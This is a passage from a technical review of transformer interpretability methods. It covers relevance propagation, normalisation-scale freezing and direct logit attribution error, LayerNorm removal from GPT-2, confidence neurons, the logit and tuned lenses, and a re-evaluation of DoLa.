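This is the same as Gradient × Input, so it does not conserve relevance among the inputs. With inputs of 2 and 0 and a relevance of 1 on the first output, the inputs get 0.24 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a hidden offset, arguing that softmax gives a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. They count this relevance as preserved, though no token receives it.

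They tested the ranking by removing the most relevant tokens first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. In the last column, the score is the share of questions for which the top-ranked token was part of the answer:

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
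| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Positive attention × gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Conservative propagation, favouring positive weights | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Rollout did worse than chance on LLaMA 2, so the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but for different reasons on different models. On the vision transformer, it also gave positive weights more influence in the linear layers to reduce noise. The same change raised conservative propagation's score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the new attention rules account for very little of the gain. On Mixtral, the rules seem to matter much more, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to its gated MLPs and the additional softmax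 used to choose between them. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, AttnLRP's lead was only 0.94 to 0.91.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much relevance survives each attention rule in vision transformers. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the total, while holding attention weights constant kept 0.82. On a plain vision transformer, AttnLRP's rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. Users who want a ranking may therefore need a different rule from users who want scores that add up to the prediction.

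Both methods also leave out token positions. A transformer receives information about word order through positional encodings, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP ignore these entirely. This violates conservation and loses the relevance that concerns structure and position. If a model relies on a word's place in the sentence, the word's relevance score should partly reflect that.

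### Windowed and linear attention

Rollout needs a class token that attends to the whole image, and ViT-B/16 is the only transformer in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues that has one. AttnLRP's published software has no rules for the windowed, reduced, multi-axis, hybrid or linear attention of the other models. It can still return a map by falling back on generic rules, but Nishankar and colleagues left these results out because they would not have represented AttnLRP.

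HiLRP addresses the gap by defining rules for basic operations instead of whole layers. It sorts these operations into linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Dividing an image into windows only rearranges tokens, so relevance passes through unchanged. The denominator in linear attention counts as a normalisation, so the method holds it constant. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) similarly propagates relevance through the individual operations that the software records for computing gradients.

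HiLRP found that when AttnLRP was extended to these models without new rules, relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large, though the heatmaps still located objects well. One cause was that timm, a widely used model library, defines its own normalisation layers, which can bypass a repair applied to the standard ones. This raises no error, so HiLRP includes a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

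HiLRP had a pointing score of 0.97 on EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM failed. But a high pointing score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct when most objects are large and central. HiLRP and the earlier benchmark also share a first author, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

HiLRP still assumes, as in ReLU networks, that positive weights make positive contributions. Like AttnLRP on vision transformers, it gives positive weights extra influence to emphasise positive evidence. The assumption holds when activations are non-negative, but in a transformer a negative activation times a positive weight is a negative contribution, and HiLRP's formula amplifies that too. The total relevance stays the same, so the conservation check would not detect the problem.

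## Treating normalisation layers as fixed scales

Conservative propagation, AttnLRP and HiLRP treat the normalisation scale as a constant, as do many other tools for language models. With a constant scale the layer is linear, so the contributions of attention heads and neurons add up. However, the tool leaves out any effect a component has by changing the scale.

The other parts of a normalisation layer need no approximation, because one can build them into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's predictions.

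### Folding gains, offsets and centring into the weights

Batch normalisation can disappear completely after training, when the mean m and variance v that it uses for each channel are stored constants. It turns a pre-activation z into

BN(z) = γ · (z − m) / √(v + ε) + β

If m = 2, v = 9, γ = 6 and β = 1, and we ignore ε, the formula reduces to 2z − 3. Doubling the channel's weights and changing its bias from b to 2b − 3 gives the same result, so we can then delete the normalisation layer.

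As the opening section showed, the next layer can absorb LayerNorm's multipliers γ (the gains) and offsets β. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so the only nonlinear step is the division, whose divisor depends on the token.

Folding the mean subtraction, or centring, takes more care. Subtracting the mean from a vector removes its component along (1, 1, …, 1). In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) explain this link using LayerNorm's definition. If every layer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, no layer can use this direction, so we can remove it from everything that writes to the stream. For example, if a neuron's output weights are (5, 1, 0), their mean is 2 and the centred weights are (3, −1, −2). The next LayerNorm would have removed the difference of (2, 2, 2) anyway. Once the embeddings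 and all other weights and biases that write to the stream are centred in the same way, the stream always has mean zero, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm give identical results.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, worked out when a LayerNorm in an arbitrary network can be replaced with RMSNorm without changing the network's output. They trace the LayerNorm's input backwards through additions and multiplications by constants. Each route must end at a linear layer, whose weights can be centred, or at an operation whose output already has mean zero. A ReLU, softmax or concatenation along the way generally breaks the equivalence. Most LayerNorms in widely used architectures passed this test, and replacing them with RMSNorm sped up inference by 2 to 12 percent without changing predictions.

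Centring is not valid for a model trained with RMSNorm, because the model can use the direction (1, 1, …, 1). For example, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Centring the vector first gives (1, −1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged, so the second entry changes sign. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, uses the same function to fold both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. According to its documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should switch off centring and the folding of offsets when a model uses RMSNorm.

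One can also centre the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, whichever normalisation the model uses. This changes the logits and the attribution scores for a single logit, but not the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Without centring, a component that raises every logit by 1 appears to support the correct answer.

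A reader comparing published weights or activations needs to know which of these steps the researchers applied. The older loader in TransformerLens folded LayerNorm and centred the weights by default, whereas version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. The two can give different activations but identical predictions, so comparing predictions alone will not reveal which version someone used.

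### Two ways to freeze the scale

Attribution tools usually freeze the scale by recording each token's own scale during a normal run and reusing it. This is exact until the tool removes or changes something.

The other way is to replace the scale with one average for all tokens, which changes the output immediately. Heimersheim (2024) did this to every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at once in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and the model broke beyond repair. Its cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability it gives to the correct next token) is usually about 3, but it stayed far above 20 or became undefined. The scale varies little between most tokens, but it is much larger for the first token of a text and for the end-of-text marker.

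Even the first kind of freezing requires knowing where the model normalises. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalise the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that when a decomposition into attention heads skipped this step, the heads' contributions summed to 3.05 times the correct total. Multiplying each head's output by γ and dividing by the measured scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. In Llama 3.1, which normalises before attention and the MLP, the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

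### Direct logit attribution and the exact direct effect

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component of a model contributed to a logit. Let r be the final residual stream, c the vector that one component added to it, w the token's unembedding vector, and s(r) the scale of the final normalisation layer. After folding and centring, the estimate is

DLA(c) = w · c / s(r)

The logit lens applies the same unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer instead of to a single component.

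The exact direct effect is the change in the logit when one subtracts c from the final residual stream and recomputes the scale:

DE(c) = w · r / s(r) − w · (r − c) / s(r − c)

It is direct because the other components keep the outputs they had, although some of them would have responded to the removal of c.

Suppose that two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the residual stream, so that its final value is (3, 4). An RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides this by √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.54, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Direct logit attribution treats the scale as fixed, so it attributes all of the logit to the first component and none to the second. But removing the second component leaves (3, 0), which lowers the scale to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41. The second component's exact direct effect is therefore −0.57.

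Frozen-scale scores have the advantage of adding up to the logit. The exact effects here, 0.85 and −0.57, add up to 0.28, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the model. Direct logit attribution is a sound way to divide up the logit that the model produced, but it is a mistake to read a score as a prediction of what removing the component would do.

Subtracting the two formulas gives the size of the error:

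DE(c) − DLA(c) = w · (r − c) · (1 / s(r) − 1 / s(r − c))

The first factor, w · (r − c), comes from everything except the component itself, so a small change in the scale can cause a large error in the component's score. If the other components together contribute 15 to a logit and removing a head changes the scale by 1 percent, the error is about 0.15, which is half the score of a head with an attribution of 0.3.

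### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A frozen scale would be exact in a model that had no per-token scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, produced such versions of all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They extended Heimersheim's method for GPT-2 Small, which froze the normalisation layers one after another and let the model adapt.

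The researchers replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over recent tokens when that layer was removed, while continuing to train the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from the first block to the last, then removed those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, removal began at training step 20 and ended at step 104 of 300, with roughly half a million tokens per step. GPT-2 XL took 800 steps and 26 hours on one GPU.

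Without further measures, training became unstable in the larger models. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

where σ is a token's standard deviation before the final LayerNorm and σ̂ is the current average over tokens, leaving out first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty encourages all tokens to have a similar scale, so that a single constant suits them better.

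As a control, they trained another copy of each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a large collection of varied text, and the increase over the control on both datasets:

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over control, The Pile | Increase over control, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
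| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

A loss increase of 0.065 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 6 percent on (geometric) average. For GPT-2 Large, the loss on The Pile rose by 0.081 compared with the original model, but most of that came from the extra training, since the control's loss also rose by 0.073. Longer training did not close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm.

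The filtering hides a more serious failure because it excluded texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this increase, with losses in the millions on single tokens, while the median loss hardly changed. LayerNorm probably limits the damage when unfamiliar input makes a vector unusually long, which a constant divisor cannot do.

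The study was published at the ICLR conference in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The preprint had concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role" in language modelling, whereas the published abstract says only that these models do not need it to perform comparably. The later claim fits the evidence better, because a model that can learn to manage without LayerNorm may still have been using it before.

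Heimersheim argued in 2024 that freezing the scale probably hides little, because GPT-2 Small adapted to it so easily. The same objection applies to this argument, and Baroni and colleagues' measurements of attribution error do not support it.

### How large the attribution error is

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and looked at the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect:

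error = average of |DLA − DE| / average of |DE| × 100%

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The intervals for the original and the control overlap widely, so the extra training may not have increased the error. The zero follows from the formulas, since both reduce to w · c divided by the scale when the scale is constant.

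An average error of half the effect is large for such a common method, but we can't tell from it how many conclusions are wrong, because we don't know how often the error would change the order of the heads or the sign of a score. The study also used a single logit, whereas researchers often study the difference between two, such as those of two candidate names. For a difference, the factor w · (r − c) contains only what separates the two tokens, so the error could be much smaller, but the study did not test this.

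Attributions computed on the model without LayerNorm are exact for that model but may not hold for the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention also falls, from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals.

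### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching tests a component by experiment. One runs the model on a corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a clean prompt, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates the results for all activations at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

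f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted) ≈ ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Here a is the activation and f is the output, typically a difference between two logits. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate measured on the corrupted prompt.

Normalisation can violate this assumption badly. It removes a vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In the earlier RMSNorm example, suppose the corrupted prompt gives the residual stream (3, 4) and the clean prompt gives (−3, −4). Patching changes the logit from 0.85 to −0.85. The gradient is about (0.181, −0.136) and the difference between the vectors is (−6, −8), so attribution patching predicts no change.

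Baroni and colleagues found no measurable improvement in attribution patching's estimates when they removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small, although one would expect the estimates to improve. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean an improvement. The average difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

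In direct logit attribution, only the final LayerNorm lies between the component and the output, so removing it removes the whole error. In the other method, a change early in the residual stream also passes through the attention softmax and the GELU neurons of every later block. The online summary of the preprint *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* concludes that these other non-linear steps must be the main limit on accuracy.

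This conclusion is reasonable for the task they tested, but it covers only one small model and one kind of prompt. LayerNorm could also still cause error in the original model, because the extra training may have made the new model rely more on its remaining non-linear steps. For the relevance scores in the previous section, Ali and colleagues got most of their improvement on film reviews from holding the normalisation scale constant. LayerNorm's share of the error therefore depends on the method and the task.

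### Confidence neurons

Some neurons act almost entirely through the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

These confidence neurons, also known as entropy neurons, write in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing there makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation layer divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The component (0, 4) in the example above did the same. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 percent. Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but makes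 the model less confident, with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

To show that the effect passes through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss on 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the scale recomputed, which gives the total effect T, and once with it frozen, which gives D. The share of the effect that passes through the scale is then

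1 − D / T

For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, T and D did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and about 80 percent of the effect came from the scale. The figure was similar for Phi-2 and for LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't need LayerNorm's centring. In Pythia and Gemma it was only 30 to 40 percent. (Stolfo and colleagues call D the direct effect, whereas the DE of Baroni and colleagues includes the change in scale. The same name therefore refers to opposite treatments of the normalisation layer.)

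A tool with a frozen scale would give these neurons scores near zero, although their influence can be large. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice in a row, the model became very confident during the repetition. They held one confidence neuron at its average activation from the first pass. The entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, fell by up to 70 percent, so this neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions and limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

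Removing LayerNorm stops these neurons from affecting the entropy. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original, replacing each of the three neurons' activations with its average lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons still had large output weights and still wrote in the directions that the unembedding ignores, so someone who looked only at the weights would have classed them as confidence neurons.

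Losing the confidence neurons may be one reason why the models without LayerNorm are overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. In GPT-2 Small, switching off three confidence neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. According to the online summary, these neurons matter much less in the largest GPT-2 models. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

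### RMSNorm models and newer ablation studies

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, while many current models use RMSNorm. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed RMSNorm during the original training of small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, on simple stories. They replaced each layer's output for a vector h with

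g · (γ ⊙ h) / s(h) + (1 − g) · k · (γ′ ⊙ h)

where s(h) is the usual scale and k a constant chosen to match it as closely as possible. The gate g falls gradually from 1 to 0, after which only fixed multiplications remain. Removing every RMSNorm except the last raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

The final normalisation layer has a separate function, which is to stop the length of the last vector from affecting the logits. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, a longer vector lowers the loss further, so training drives the logits up. Kanavalau and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that ties the scale to a fixed target. The penalty in the GPT-2 study instead compared each token with the current average, which could itself drift, and this might have contributed to the overconfidence. A model that keeps its final RMSNorm also keeps the error in direct logit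 attribution, however few other normalisation layers it has.

Differences between components can look clearer in models without normalisation than in models with it. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic without RMSNorm, as is common in this kind of research. With RMSNorm, the same patterns appeared but the differences were smaller.

Researchers who trace circuits in larger models generally keep the normalisation layers and treat their scales as constant. If they then draw the contributions as a graph, it omits any influence that passes through the scale, so a confidence neuron would have almost no connection to the output in that graph.

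Treating the scale as fixed may not matter for many questions. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) froze the scale of the final RMSNorm in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and the main effects kept their signs, positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2. But the study also found that, for one MLP layer in Qwen2.5 and one attention layer in Llama 3.2, attribution at a fixed scale had the opposite sign to a measurement of how the layer transmitted changes in its input. The attribution measures a layer's contribution to the present output, which can differ from its response to a change even when the scale has little effect.

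Freezing the scale can also make an experiment more precise. When an attention head is removed, other heads sometimes take over its function, but the removal also changes the scale for everything downstream, which could be mistaken for that takeover. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested for this by holding the scale at its value from the intact model. The known backup heads kept 81 percent of their increase in effect, so rescaling did not cause most of the increase. Freezing the scale also improved the method's ability to tell backup heads from others, from 0.941 to 0.983 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

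In other cases the choice changes the result considerably. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four selected entries with very large activations to zero before the attention layers of two models. The scores, in percent, on two benchmarks for extracting information from text were:

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Entries deleted, scale recomputed | Entries deleted, scale frozen |
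|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters, FDA | 38.28 | 2.34 | 7.03 |
| 340 million parameters, SWDE | 30.47 | 2.34 | 29.69 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, FDA | 64.84 | 16.41 | 10.94 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, SWDE | 53.12 | 41.41 | 19.53 |

Deleting large entries reduces the scale, so the remaining entries become larger after normalisation. In the smaller model, this enlargement caused nearly all the damage on SWDE, and freezing the scale almost restored the original score. In the larger model, freezing the scale lowered the score on both benchmarks, so the enlargement had partly made up for the missing entries. An ablation that lets the scale change can therefore overstate the importance of what it removes in one model and understate it in another.

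## Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

The logit lens takes the whole residual stream at a middle layer, applies the final normalisation layer and the unembedding, and returns a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped there. Direct logit attribution freezes the normalisation scale, but the logit lens recalculates it at each layer, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

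Let h be the residual stream at a middle layer and W the unembedding. The model's final logits are

logits = W · Norm(h + everything the remaining layers add)

and the lens computes

LogitLens(h) = W · Norm(h)

The lens therefore replaces the contributions of all later layers with zero.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The lens gave readable results for much of the network. The earliest layers produced nonsense or simple guesses, and later layers gradually approached the final prediction. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". The early layers almost never showed the input token.

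The lens can also miss information that the model has. In one test, GPT-2 was given an explanation that "when people say plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by the same phrase cut off after "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers. The model had clearly kept some record of the word, perhaps at its earlier position in the text. *PatchLens* (2026) points out more generally that information a model relies on later may never appear among the top tokens, and that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten.

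### The assumption of shared coordinates and scale

The lens assumes that middle layers represent predictions in the same coordinates as the final layer, and at a similar scale. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 does, but the lens would return nonsense. This is unlikely because each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few large ones.

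Suppose a model has only two tokens, "cat" with the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). If the residual stream is (1, 2) at a middle layer, the lens shows "dog". If the remaining layers add (3, 0) for every input, the final vector is (4, 2) and the model predicts "cat". The lens is wrong because it leaves out this constant. It would also be wrong if the middle layers stored the two tokens' scores in the opposite order and a later layer swapped them.

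The lens can also mislead when one entry of the residual stream is much larger than the rest. Suppose the first two entries of a three-entry vector are the scores for two tokens, the second of which is "dog". After an RMSNorm with multipliers of 1, the vector (1, 2, 0) gives "dog" a probability of 68 percent. If the third entry is 100 in the middle layers and a later layer removes it, the final prediction is still 68 percent. In the middle layers, however, normalising shrinks both scores almost to zero, so the lens shows nearly even odds. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found such large entries in Pythia 12B, where two dimensions dominate the variation in the residual stream from layer 4 onwards.

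### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and got little useful information from it. A modified version, which keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers before it, helped somewhat, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B it still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The difference from GPT-2 may come from which coordinates each model uses for its input and output, rather than from GPT-2 discarding its input at once while BLOOM and OPT keep it until late layers.

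Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. They averaged the probability of each token over many texts, once for the lens (q) and once for the model's final output (p), and compared the averages by

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits, which means that the lens gave the model's usual tokens, on geometric average, 16 to 32 times too little probability. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. With so large a bias, a token's rise from layer to layer may show only the lens's error shrinking, and not the model gathering evidence for the token.

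### How the tuned lens corrects each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adds a learned correction for every layer ℓ:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

The vector bₗ approximates what later layers add on average, which would repair the first "cat" and "dog" example. The matrix Aₗ changes coordinates, which would repair the swapped example. Training starts with no correction and adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, leaving the model unchanged. It brings the lens's probabilities close to those of the model's final layer, again measured by D. Training a full set of corrections takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

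The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer, including on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with no significant loss on conversations.

The logit lens and the tuned lens can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer to a question stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on that answer. A positive correlation means that questions learned later tend to need more layers, as one would expect. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of 11 tasks, but on RTE, which tests whether one sentence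 follows from another, it gave 0.156 and the logit lens gave 0.347.

### Whether the correction adds information

The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so whatever it shows comes from the model. In the tuned lens, each trained matrix A has nearly 17 million entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and it could learn to predict the output from features that the model never uses.

Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's output rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. This answers only part of the objection, because the lens could still learn a shortcut from a middle layer to the final prediction that the model itself doesn't use.

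Their causal experiment tests the shortcut more directly. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens. They then replaced the stream's component along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's own output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they checked whether such changes shifted the lens and the model towards the same tokens. The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat more than the logit lens did at every layer, but both agreed with it less in early layers, so early readings are less reliable.

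Some published conclusions depend on those early readings. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B. At the first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third for the final predictions. They conclude that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them later. But a tuned lens would also give this result if the early layers contained no usable prediction. It would then do best by setting A to zero and choosing b to reproduce the average output, so the frequent token on top would come from the lens and not from the layer.

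Gupta, Yeung and colleagues have stronger evidence about the middle layers because it includes an experiment without the lens. For multiple-choice questions, the valid options (A, B, C and D) became the tuned lens's top predictions in the first half of the network, and the choice between them followed later. The researchers then copied the residual stream from a prompt about the sentiment of a film review into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. The change happened at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated.

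### Choosing a layer for steering

A lens that predicts the final output well may still be wrong for other purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the two lenses as guides to steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to make a certain answer more likely. It scored each layer by the share of prompts for which the lens's top token was the correct answer.

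On geography questions, the logit lens scored 0.002 at the last layer of Qwen-1.5B, and the tuned lens scored 0.576. Billa attributes the logit lens's low score to a mismatch in normalisation. That is odd, because the lens omits nothing at the last layer and should reproduce the model's output exactly.

For steering, the logit lens did better. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B at each of its 26 layers to find the one with the largest effect, then checked how much of that effect one gets at the layer where each lens scores highest:

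| Task family | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's choice | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

Billa explains that a steering vector affects the output through the model's own unembedding, without a learned correction, so the logit lens measures what matters for steering. A concept that only the tuned lens can decode is present in the layer but not yet in a form that the output uses. The logit lens chose the wrong layer only for geography, where it picked the last one. In another of Billa's comparisons, which excludes the last layer, it finds the best layer for geography too.

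The evidence for some rows is thin. Billa computed the analogy vector from only three prompts with the target answer, and the word-change vector from only four. The table also covers only one model.

Billa's trained probes show the danger of extra parameters more clearly, because their high accuracy gave little indication of where steering would work. A simple classifier could tell the target answer from others with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the same procedure worked fairly well, raising the probability by 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

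### DoLa and the missing softmax

DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the logit lens to change what a model writes. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises steeply between an early layer and the last is more likely to be true. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose lens probabilities differ most from the final ones and gives each token x the score

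F(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_early(x))

DoLa excludes low-probability tokens. If one token rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and another from 0.01 to 0.30, their scores are about 0.3 and 3.4, so DoLa ranks the second higher. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues reported large gains from DoLa on the Llama 1 models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested it on ten models from seven families. Their benchmarks included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its MC2 measure is the share of the total score that goes to true answers. For Llama 7B, the original study reported a rise in MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64, but the correct figure was 0.52.

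The original evaluation left out the softmax, so it scored answers of several words by adding up the raw values of F for their tokens instead of the log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise their sum. The raw values were positive, which gave longer answers an advantage. For example, ten tokens scoring 1.5 each add up to 15, while five tokens scoring 2 each add up to 10. In several questions the true answer was the longest and scored highest for that reason.

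To confirm this, Da Silva and colleagues produced the same bias without DoLa. They shifted the models' ordinary logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. The MC2 scores for seven of the models were:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DoLa without softmax | Ordinary logits plus 20, without softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
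| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

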